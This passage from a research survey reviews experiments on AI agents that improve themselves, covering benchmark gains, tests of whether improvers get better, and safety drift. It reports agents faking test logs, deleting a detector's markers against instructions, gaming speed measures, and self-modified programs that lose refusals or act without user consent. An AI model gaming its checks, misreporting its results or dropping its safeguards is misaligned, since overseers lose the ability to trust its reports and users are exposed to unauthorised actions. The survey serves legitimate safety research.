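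| Before any change | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Become generally more capable | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Improve reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Improve at multi-step tool use ("agentic") | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Improve the use of knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |
| Improve on this benchmark | No such run | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

The last row combines three runs, one for each benchmark. A job on Terminal-Bench counts as passed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

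### How much a named goal helped

The Terminal-Bench results give the clearest support for naming the goal, because the agent scored higher after runs with more precise goals. It passed 11 of the 89 tasks at the start, 8 after the general run, 13 after the agentic run and 16 after the run whose goal named the benchmark.

SimpleQA was an exception to this pattern. The agent given the knowledge goal did much better than the one given the general goal, but the agent told to improve on SimpleQA itself ended with 82 fewer correct answers than it started with. That agent could have asked for its score during the run, but the score did not affect which versions the controller accepted.

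Naming a goal helped even less with reasoning. The general run gained more on GPQA Diamond than the reasoning run did. On AIME, the agent practising tool use scored best and the one working on knowledge came second, ahead of the agent that had AIME as its target.

If the goal's wording made no difference, single runs under the general, capability and benchmark goals would still finish in the predicted order one time in six. The predicted order held for one of the three abilities, and chance alone would produce at least one such match about 42% of the time.

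Chance also affects the individual scores. Qu and colleagues say their scores on GPQA Diamond, AIME and SimpleQA are averages over three attempts at each question. But every AIME score they publish corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, and every SimpleQA score to a whole number of questions out of 500. Averages over three attempts would rarely all come out that way, so the scores may reflect one attempt per question. If so, chance could typically shift the difference between two scores by about 2 points on SimpleQA, 5 on GPQA Diamond and 12 on AIME. On Terminal-Bench, the typical shift is about 5 points.

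By that standard, the 6-point gain on SimpleQA under the knowledge goal and the same agent's 12-point loss on GPQA Diamond are probably both real. The agentic run's gain of two jobs on Terminal-Bench and the rises on AIME could easily be luck. The general run's 8-point gain on GPQA Diamond falls in between.

A longer test would not remove chance variation between runs. In a second run under the same goal, the agent might choose a different project and end up very different. The final agents from the knowledge and general runs clearly differ on SimpleQA, by 54 questions in 500, but one run of each can't show that the goal caused the difference. Naming a capability plausibly helps an agent by making clear what to test, but these runs are weak evidence for that. Several repeats under each goal would be much more informative than another benchmark.

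### Gains in one ability and losses in another

Across the general run and the three capability runs, the agent's final scores rose in eight cases, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Every run had a lower score on at least one test, despite instructions to avoid any losses. The trade-off was clearest in the knowledge run, where the agent answered 30 more questions correctly on SimpleQA and 24 fewer on GPQA Diamond.

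Stronger improvers also made the agent worse on some tests. In parallel runs, Qu and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, try to improve the Qwen agent from outside, using either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. In all eight of these runs without visible benchmark scores, the agent ended up worse on at least one test. Under the general goal, Sol lowered the agent's scores on all four tests, including from 53.3% to 36.7% on AIME.

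The outside improvers worked much faster than the Qwen agent, which took 25 to 29 hours to improve itself. Sol finished each of these runs in about an hour and a quarter, and Astra took between four and seven hours. In three of its four runs, Sol had a new harness accepted in all ten rounds. Neither outside model ended a run with new weights in place. Qu and colleagues suggest that these habits may partly explain why the stronger models were not reliably better improvers. Speed would matter less if the improvers could tell which of their changes had helped.

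An agent usually notices only the losses it tests for. If it checks a new version with fifty factual questions, it may find that factual recall has improved but miss that the new version is worse at physics. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a related danger for experimenters, which is that a single total at the end can rise while earlier abilities decline. The paper proposes tracking each ability separately after every update.

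An instruction to preserve existing abilities did not preserve them in these runs. This matters for safety because an instruction to preserve refusals or honesty would also depend on someone checking them. The experiment did not measure refusals or honesty, so it doesn't show whether they declined.

### From a vague ambition to a training plan

Unlike Qu and colleagues' general goal, which leaves the direction open, the goals in *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) name a direction but little else. They resemble the vague ambitions that people set themselves, such as "become a better physicist". The agent must decide what its goal requires, find out where it falls short, choose training data and a method, and make its own tests. It may change its weights or its harness. Experts wrote 520 questions covering six such goals, and the agent's changes count as progress only if they help on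 those questions. The questions are hidden, so the agent has to guess what the experts mean by "better".

The agents in *Aspire* routinely completed cycles of training and harness editing, but gains from new weights were rare and unstable. The best harness an agent produced scored below the human-engineered harness Qwen-Agent, so the agents still had room to improve their harnesses.

Wu and colleagues trace the failures to decisions made before and after training. When the goal was vague, agents spent more of their effort interpreting it. They then often trained on data that did not match the goal, and they trusted overly narrow tests of their own. For instance, an agent told to become a better physicist might treat physics as solving textbook exercises, because it can check the answers, and then measure its progress with more exercises of the same kind.

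*StudyBench* (2026) shows that such progress may carry over poorly to harder problems. It gives models textbook material and tests them both on similar exercises and on harder problems that the material makes solvable. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites prompts, raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score on the exercises from 17.05 to 34.85. On the harder problems, the best method raised the model's score only from 0 to 7.04. An agent that looked only at its exercise scores would overestimate how much of the intended ability it had acquired.

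An explicit goal removes part of this difficulty. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes PostTrainBench, in which an agent must also find and prepare all its training data. But the agent knows that the tests cover specific subjects, such as grade-school arithmetic, medical questions or writing correct calls to software functions, so it can check whether its data resemble the problems it will face. It can't do this with a goal like "become a better physicist", although such a goal is closer to what people usually want from a student or a colleague.

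### Choosing changes by reading code

Some improvement seems possible without any test of performance during the process. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, wanted to avoid the expense of testing. A system that tries 50 candidate versions on 60 programming tasks must make 3,000 attempts. Their method, ELITE, compares the candidates' code instead. It changes the harness and leaves the model's weights alone:

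1. The agent reads its own source code and a short history of past changes, then proposes several improvements. Each proposal names a limitation, a way to fix it and the conditions for calling the work complete.
2. It builds each improvement separately, always starting from the same parent version.
3. Ordinary scripts discard versions that don't run, lack a required interface or alter parts they should leave alone.
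4. The model compares the surviving versions and looks for mechanisms that complement, duplicate or contradict one another, or that are unfinished or needlessly complicated.
5. It writes the compatible mechanisms into the parent as one coherent change. If the result fails a stricter set of scripts, the parent continues unchanged.

No step in ELITE compares versions by how many problems they solve. Yet on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, or from 36 tasks to about 51. Two systems that do use task scores to guide their search, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 86.7% and 88.3%. ELITE trailed the Huxley-Gödel Machine by less than two tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It was also 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Without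 further changes, the improved agent averaged 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot, two other coding benchmarks.

This is the best evidence here that an agent can make large, useful changes without seeing how well they work. But the designers helped set the standard of improvement by choosing coding as the field, writing the prompts that guide the comparison and deciding what the scripts check. When Ren and colleagues removed the scripts that filter out invalid versions, performance collapsed. These scripts don't measure how capable an agent is, but they stop the process from building on broken software.

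The rest of the standard came from the model's existing knowledge of good software. Coding suits this method because missing features and clumsy tools are often visible in the source code, and models are trained on a great deal of text about both. An agent that starts at 60% may also have many obvious faults to correct. The result therefore doesn't imply that the method would keep finding improvements once those faults are fixed, or that it would work for physics.

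In both Sol's general run and Ren and colleagues' ELITE experiment, a new version had to pass checks that it worked, but not checks that it was better. Sol's ten new harnesses left the Qwen agent worse on every test, while ELITE's made a coding agent much better. The experiments used different starting agents and tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from ELITE's method of comparing alternatives. The ELITE experiment was also narrower, and an agent with broad abilities has more abilities that a change can harm.

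### Whether an agent can judge its own attempts

ELITE avoids having the agent judge its own performance. *S3Gym* (2026), from researchers at ByteDance and two other organisations, tests that judgement directly with seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Snake and Tetris. The agent practises under forgiving rules and is tested under stricter ones. For each move, it states the reward it expects. The program has the real reward but doesn't show it to the agent, which can still see what happens next in the game.

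Here the designers decided what "better" meant, and the agent knew the rules. It only had to recognise good play and learn from it. It could do so by keeping a full record of its practice games, writing a summary of lessons, or training on moves it had rated highly.

Neither kind of note was always better. In a game based on *Plants vs. Zombies*, GPT-5.5's later scores averaged about 18 points above its starting score when it kept the full record, but only about 1 point above when it kept summaries. In Chess, a puzzle about predicting the positions of pieces, summaries helped GPT-5.5 and the full record made almost no difference. *S3Gym* suggests that summaries work when a game has a few general rules to learn, and fail when success depends on exact details. These averages don't count any period below the starting score, so a small positive figure may just be fluctuation.

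The training experiment updated Qwen3-8B 19 times in succession. The table shows its results alongside how reliably models judge their own moves, which the researchers measured on seven other models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, over 116,117 moves. A judgement counts as correct if it matches the game's result on whether the move earned anything.

| Game | Correct self-judgements | Score before training | Score after training |
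|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Evolution | 67% | 0 | 8.7 on average, 30 at best |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88% | 23 | 6 after every update |
| Snake | 88% | 0 | 1 after three updates, later 0 |
| Chess | 50% | 0 | 0.07 after the last update |
| Tetris | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Nullify | 83% | 0 | 0 |
| Minesweeper | 82% | 0 | 0 |

The high percentages overstate how well the models predict rewards, because most moves in several of these games earn nothing and a model that always predicted no reward would often be right. In Plants vs. Zombies, the models usually recognised a useful move but badly misjudged how much it was worth. In Chess, their predictions were no better than a coin toss, and in 37% of moves they expected a reward and didn't get one.

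Within the seven models' own runs, the accuracy of an agent's self-judgements had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the next change in its score. The clearest gain from training came in Trust Evolution, a game of cooperation and betrayal where self-judgement was poor, and the worst damage came where judgements were most often correct. This second comparison is weak evidence on its own because it involves different models.

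*S3Gym* concludes that recognising good moves isn't enough for an agent to improve unless it also turns what it recognises into a usable strategy. This is reasonable, but each score comes from only three games, so chance variation could hide a real link between recognising good moves and improving. The result is better evidence that recognising good moves doesn't guarantee improvement than that it makes no difference.

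### What the later rounds added

The knowledge run of Qu and colleagues is the best evidence of continued improvement. The agent first rewrote its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train new weights, which raised the score to 88.0%. Each step added 15 correct answers, which could be due to chance, but the total gain of 30 is much less likely to be.

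An updated agent continued the work and improved the result again, which Qu and colleagues call sustained recursive improvement. But they did not test whether the original agent could have written 48 equally good examples, so the run doesn't show that the first update helped the agent find the second. Sol, which never changed, raised SimpleQA to 86.6% in less than a twentieth of the time.

Their other runs provide less evidence that later rounds helped. Under the general goal, the agent had one harness change accepted in nearly 29 hours and otherwise kept testing itself and studying its failures. Under the agentic goal, it went through seven new harnesses, which together added two passes on Terminal-Bench.

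In other experiments, longer runs often brought no further improvement and sometimes made performance worse. On *StudyBench*, the methods whose progress researchers tracked levelled off well before using up their computing budgets. In *Aspire*, continued search and training could erase earlier gains. In *S3Gym*, Qwen3-8B's first update cut its score on Plants vs. Zombies from 23 to 6, and the next 18 updates did not restore it.

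*Beyond Endpoint Performance* studied agents that keep a fixed model and revise their stored skills, and found that extra computation did not reliably produce better agents. The main obstacle was judging the candidates, which fits the other failures well. Qu and colleagues' setup stores every accepted version, so an agent that had made itself worse could go back to an earlier one. But it would have to know which version was better, and it often can't determine that from its own tests.

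## Experiments with a score to raise, and the test for recursion

Several agents in the last section got worse because they couldn't tell which of their versions was better. Scored self-improvement experiments use benchmark results to pick the better version, and they have produced some of the largest measured gains. Their designers also often claim that the improvement is recursive, which requires a separate test.

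### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the system in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* tries rewrites out instead of proving in advance that they help. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single agent, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A fixed module reads the parent's code and past results, and writes an instruction about what to improve.
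3. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code, for example by adding a tool.
4. The system scores the new agent on a coding benchmark.
5. A new agent that works joins the archive and can become a parent, even if it scored lower than its own parent.

The choice of parent has to balance agents with high scores against agents with few offspring. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system in which an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score and inversely proportional to its number of working offspring. An agent that scores 30% and has one working offspring is therefore 2.4 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 50% and has four.

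Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because some of them introduced features that later led to large gains in their descendants. A system that always edited its best agent would have discarded these agents. Performance fell when the developers removed the archive.

In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) reports that this took 80 iterations. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, a step that ranked several candidate solutions, and a record of earlier failures. These changes also helped when the developers swapped in a different language model, so their benefit wasn't limited to one model. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since ELITE, the 2026 method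 from the last section, started with an agent that already solved 60% of the tasks on a later benchmark.

The system also gamed a measure. Its agents sometimes wrote a fake log showing that they had run and passed tests, then relied on that log as if it were real. The developers built a detector for this behaviour and told the system to improve its score on that detector. Many of the resulting changes addressed the problem, but one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to. Anyone who read only the score would have thought the problem was solved, but the developers caught the removal because the archive recorded every change.

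Sakana AI argues that a better score also means the system has become better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding job. This is plausible, but a benchmark of other people's software problems doesn't directly measure the ability to self-improve. The developers also ran a control without self-improvement, which did far worse. That result supports letting the improver change during a run, but it doesn't separately measure how good the later improvers were.

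### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, also from 2025, uses a simpler rule, in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. The paper ranks agents by a weighted sum, with half the weight on benchmark performance and a quarter each on cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model fees, the agent's score on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%.

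Progress was uneven, with scores of 44% after round 12, 27% after round 13, 53% after round 14 and 51% at the end. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores on questions that helped to select the agents, so it is probably slightly too high. The overall rise is still much too large to be due to chance.

### Hyperagents and an improver that can edit itself

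In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the module that decides what to improve never changes. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting better at the task helps with self-modification only if the two need similar skills. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

Hyperagents avoid both limitations because they can also edit the part of themselves that makes changes. That part starts out very simple. It receives the location of the code and of earlier results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The underlying model and the evaluation stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

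The hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, although nobody had designed them specifically for coding. They also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots, where the older system struggled unless people customised it. Some of their edits changed the improvement process itself, for example by adding a lasting memory and a way to track performance across versions.

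Zhang and colleagues then tested hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing better agents for this task. This result is more relevant to recursion than a higher score on the original tasks, because it concerns the ability to improve an agent. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

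### AIDE² and its eight-day run

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites an agent for machine-learning research. The system has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent gets a piece of code, a measure to improve and a fixed sum to spend on model fees and running its programs. It sees its scores on public data and submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score across all the tasks.

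In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades of earlier versions and rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far. Because spending is fixed, a higher grade means better research for the same money.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version divides its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and its prompts contain short summaries instead of the full history. The summaries made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which leaves more money for further attempts.

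Seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence of progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that if all 99 proposals were exactly as good as the original and their scores differed only by independent noise, the system would still accept 4.2 of them on average, and seven or more about one time in nine. Weco's two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

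Tests that were not used in selection are much better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four such benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four.

The final agent also gamed its measures less often. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the speedup survived when the programs were used to train a model. The original agent gamed the measure in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the final agent in 12 (32%). The human-built agent did so in 15 (39%), three more than the final agent, a difference that could easily be chance. In another case, the final agent repaired a scoring script that marked every test as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was helpful, but an agent that can repair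 its evaluation might also be able to alter it in its own favour.

The improver did not change during the eight days. The human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made all 99 rewrites of an agent running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The two agents have similar designs, but by the definition used earlier, this is closer to improvement by an outside agent than to self-improvement. Using the human-built agent also weakens the comparison between eight days of automated work and two years of human work, because the automated work relied on what those two years had produced.

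Weco has published a scale of four levels of recursive self-improvement, which iCompaas's *RSI Lab* summarises:

| Level | What the system does | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0, delegation | Runs its own improvement process, but improves more slowly than people could improve it | Probably the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents |
| 1, net positive | Improves itself more efficiently than people improve it by hand | AIDE² |
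| 2, ignition | Becomes better at improving itself, on the same budget | None |
| 3, inflection | Makes growing gains with a fixed amount of effort | None |

Weco thus claims only level 1 for AIDE². Recursion in the sense used here begins at level 2, because level 1 compares the system with human engineers, not with its own earlier ability to improve.

### The test for recursion

To test whether a later version of an improver is better at improving agents than an earlier one, experimenters give each version an identical copy of a starting agent and the same budget, then compare the two resulting agents on hidden tests. They need to repeat the whole comparison several times because each run depends partly on luck. The test also works when one program is both improver and agent, because each version can be told to edit a copy of the earlier version's code.

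Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver *I* works on starting agent *s* with a given budget. Recursion requires g(s, I₃) to be larger than g(s, I₀) for the same *s*, where I₀ is the original improver and I₃ the version after three rounds. An ordinary run shows only g(s₀, I₀) and later g(s₃, I₃). Both the agent and the improver have changed by then, so either could explain the difference.

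Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent solves 40 of 100 hidden problems. Over four rounds its score rises to 46, 54, 64 and 76, so it gains 6, 8, 10 and then 12 points. The growing gains look like recursion. The experimenters then run the swap test from two starting points, the original agent and the version after three rounds:

| Starting agent (invented scores) | Result with the original improver | Result with the improver after three rounds |
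|---|---|---|
| Original, 40 | 46 | 46 |
| After three rounds, 64 | 76 | 76 |

Both versions of the improver produce the same result from each starting point, so the improver has not become any better. The gains grew because the agent became easier to improve. Perhaps the first few changes fixed how it ran its programs, which made its remaining mistakes easy for any improver to find. The original run produced only the top left and bottom right results, which fit both this explanation and recursion.

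If an agent's gains shrink from 12 points to 2 as it approaches a perfect score, its improver may still be getting better. In a swap test, the later improver might add 15 points to the original agent, compared with 12 for the first improver.

The two starting agents have to be identical, because agents with equal scores can differ in how easily they are improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the example of two agents that both score zero, where any improver would add 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other. If an experimenter gave one agent to an early improver and the other to a later improver, the gains would differ greatly even if the improvers were equally good.

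A common alternative is to run the whole process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment used this kind of control. The comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a full run, but the two runs soon produce different agents, so it can't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one if both started from the same agent.

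Weco compared two improvers in a swap test, which it calls an ignition test. One was the research agent discovered at step 47, and the other was the human-built agent that served as the improver in the original run. Each improver had three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the step-47 agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the discovered improver and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered improver got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

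That reading is right. With three runs on each side, even the most one-sided outcome, in which all three runs of the new improver beat all three of the old, would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two were equally good. The test also compares the discovered agent with a strong human-built improver, not with the much simpler agent it grew out of, so the discovered agent could have become better at improving agents without passing.

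A clear win in a swap test would establish one recursive step. Testing the growth condition discussed earlier, that the gains keep growing, would require repeated swap tests on successive versions.

### How many published claims include the test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. Of all the papers they found, 114 reported an experiment with an actual improvement loop, and 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

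Among those 90 studies, 26 claimed that the improver itself got better. They supported the claim in different ways:

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, identical start, equal budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, identical start, equal budget not stated | 3 |
| A changing improver against a fixed one over a whole run | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as a changing evaluator against a fixed one | 9 |
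| None | 3 |

Only the four studies in the first row (15%) ran the full test. Most of the others made some relevant comparison, and the results nearly always favoured their own system. The audit therefore shows that most of these claims lack the evidence they need, but not that the claims are false.

The four full tests provide some evidence that recursion can happen. In MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a system, and an updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. STOP, an earlier program that improves its own code for improving code, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The other two studies reported that the later improver was better. But in one of them, MASS, the same model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and the improvement measured by model judges did not appear on two benchmarks that a computer could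 check.

The strict rule also excluded the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*, because the experiment moved the part that does tasks to the new job along with the improver. However, the paper's 3 November 2026 version, which appeared after the audit's search had closed, reports a further comparison that attributes nearly all the benefit to the improver. This considerably strengthens the evidence that the hyperagents had learned something about how to improve agents.

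The studies' other tests also have weaknesses that make the claims harder to assess. Only 60% of the 90 studies evaluated their systems on tasks that weren't used to select changes. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results outside the loop, so readers of most studies can't tell how much a lucky run contributed.

Even these figures may be too high. A language model coded the papers first, and a person then independently coded a random sample of 30. They disagreed in 177 cases, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of them. Among the sampled studies that called themselves recursive, the corrected shares were 45% for separate test tasks and 14% for repeated runs. The count of four full tests is more reliable, because an independent coder checked every study that claimed a better improver. The search may still have missed work that doesn't use the phrase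 "recursive self-improvement". As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same standard to 20 established studies, most of them outside the search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had run the full test.

### When the gains level off

Scores in these systems often stop rising after a few rounds. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) attributes this to the fixed evaluator. Once an agent has learned everything a benchmark can distinguish, the score no longer guides it, and improvement slows or stalls.

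The underlying model can also limit improvement. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports little improvement from its method on competition mathematics and graduate science questions. The agent used a reasoning model, o3-mini, which alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests. The agent as a whole averaged 76% at the start. In many runs, the agent just passed the question to o3-mini, so changes to the rest of its code could add little. Some new components may have hurt performance by interrupting the model's reasoning.

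Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected further cases from published experiments. ECG-RSI reduced its error rate on the data that guided it from about 40% to 21% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Each gain was less than a quarter of the one before, far too small for sustained growth. Another system, DataFoundry, fell from 66.1 to 58.3 on finance questions when it ran for one round past its best.

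The agents also have difficulty stopping at the right time. In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark on which agents improve training data, 78% of searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower one. A system can avoid this loss by keeping its best version, but a version may look best partly by luck. Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates and found that 19 had first scored higher than the average of their later scores.

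A score can also keep rising after the real improvement has ended. In tests of RRSI, a method for improving harnesses, a variant without the safeguards against overfitting scored 92.8 on the tasks used to guide its changes, the highest of any variant. On unfamiliar tasks it averaged 40.3, within a point of the unmodified harness. In a separate study, a model was trained on its own judgements, and the share of its answers that its judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy on hidden questions stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers, so a second model as judge would not have exposed the problem.

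Other scored systems carry part of their improvement over to new problems. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on its 60 selection tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of 42.4 points, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not used. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes HarnessOpt-Bench, which tests edited harnesses on hidden problems. Its 111 runs covered five models and four tasks, and the results varied sharply by model and by task.

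When a test stops being informative, one response is to change it as the agent improves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does this, and checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference before using it. But changing the evaluator can make the final score harder to interpret. The panel that graded the system's mathematical proofs included a grader the system had developed. With that grader, the system scored higher than a human-engineered system, but without it the two were about equal, at 4.03 and 4.08.

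## Experiments on whether safety survives self-modification

If an agent's benchmark score depends only on programming, a change that makes the agent less likely to refuse dangerous requests or to ask permission before acting can survive as long as the agent's programs get better. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether agents kept such safety habits while they improved at something else.

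### How drift happens without bad intentions

Drift can begin when an agent keeps a change because it is useful, but the change also introduces an unsafe habit. The next round starts from the changed version, so later work builds on the habit. If no test covers the habit, it won't lower the agent's test results.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case involving a program that needs a user's consent before it acts. In each round, the language model Devstral 2, instructed to preserve every permission rule, proposed two cheaper versions of the program. The cheapest version that passed the tests became the current one.

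- **Rounds 1 to 3.** The tests covered 12 routine situations. By round 3, the program stored the user's consent and reused it, and the cost of a routine workload had dropped from 1,584 units to 396. But the program didn't properly check whether the stored consent still applied.
- **Round 4.** The experimenters doubled the number of tests, adding situations in which permissions change. The program failed, and so did both new proposals. The rule for such cases was to leave the current program running.
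- **Rounds 5 to 12.** The same thing happened every time. Over nine rounds, all 18 proposals failed, and the faulty program was still running at the end. In 24 hidden tests, it took 15 unauthorised actions.

In another consent history, the repair added a check that nothing had changed since the user agreed. The test made four requests, and the user withdrew consent halfway through. The faulty program carried out all four, while the repaired one carried out the first two and refused the rest. But the repaired program asked the user four times instead of once, and its cost rose from 16 units to 50. Selecting for low cost therefore favors programs without the check.

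This pattern was common in the 72 consent histories where the model edited the current program to make it cheaper. An unsafe program replaced a safe one 61 times, and the unsafe program was cheaper in 60 of those cases. The unsafe programs then mostly stayed in place, and the cost did not change in 564 of the 626 unsafe rounds.

Devstral itself never changed, so this was not self-improvement in the sense used earlier. But the mechanism only requires that each round start from the previous round's result, as happens in self-improving agents.

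### Four routes to less safe behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such effects in existing self-improving systems. They examined changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it does the steps of a job). They also tried a simple countermeasure for each kind of change, usually an added instruction.

| Route and system | Measure | Before self-improvement | Afterwards | With a countermeasure |
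|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: Absolute-Zero, 7 billion weights | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: SE-Agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools: an agent adopting outside code | Refusals of code with a hidden malicious part | No earlier version | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: AFlow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

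Some agents improve themselves by changing their weights. In Absolute-Zero, for example, a model invents programming problems and trains itself by solving them. Every model of this kind that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, as did a larger model trained on planning tasks generated by a language model. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer through increasingly difficult tasks, refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites before training but did neither afterwards.

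Earlier research found that ordinary further training can also weaken a model's refusals. To find out how much of the loss comes from self-training itself, experimenters would have to train the same model for just as long on problems written by people.

SE-Agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and saved strategies that had helped to its memory, while its weights stayed the same. It refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code without these notes in its prompt and 87 with them, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. It isn't clear whether the strategies themselves caused this, since any long passage of programming advice might make a model more inclined to write code.

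Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, the share of unsafe answers was steady for 50 rounds and then jumped by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This result comes from a single history, with ten test questions at each point. In a broader test, the researchers wrote 40 misleading histories themselves and gave them to seven models. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the histories. The broader test is good evidence that models follow misleading histories, but it doesn't show that they would often create such histories themselves.

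In the tool experiments, an agent made a tool for a harmless job and then faced a second job where using the tool carelessly could do damage. Across eight models and 25 pairs of jobs, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. We can't attribute this to tool reuse without knowing how often the same models act unsafely when they write new code for the second job.

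In a separate test, the best of six models refused 7.3% of the software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. Telling that model to consider safety first raised its refusals to 69%. Much of its failure therefore came from not checking for problems.

AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how an agent wrote ordinary programs. The best workflow made three attempts at each job, then chose or combined the results, preferring more complete answers. That preference works against refusals, because a refusal is never the most complete answer. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt independently had the original 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the measured rate. Three attempts by the same model usually agree more than this calculation assumes, so other effects probably contributed.

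Most of the countermeasures recovered some of the lost safety, but none recovered all of it. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. However, a workflow can filter out refusals whether or not the model is weak.

### Why a detected failure can persist

A system may detect an unsafe change and still use it. Zhang and colleagues separated detection from the decisions that follow, using small programs that must respect permissions. Each program started out correct. To count as fully correct, a program had to respect permissions and complete all permitted work, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

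| What varied | Unsafe under the first rule | Unsafe under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from the archive by old scores, or by fresh scores | 22 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| When nothing passes, keep the current program, or return to the original | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Repair the failed program, or write a new version from the original | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

The first comparison shows that programs that are correct under one set of rules can become unsafe when the rules change. After the programs had passed every test, the rules changed so that permission depended on something new, such as whether a manager's own access was still valid. In an initial study of 72 histories, this made 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe, while the original programs still worked correctly. In a separate study where the rules never changed, all 792 of Sol's selected versions had been correct.

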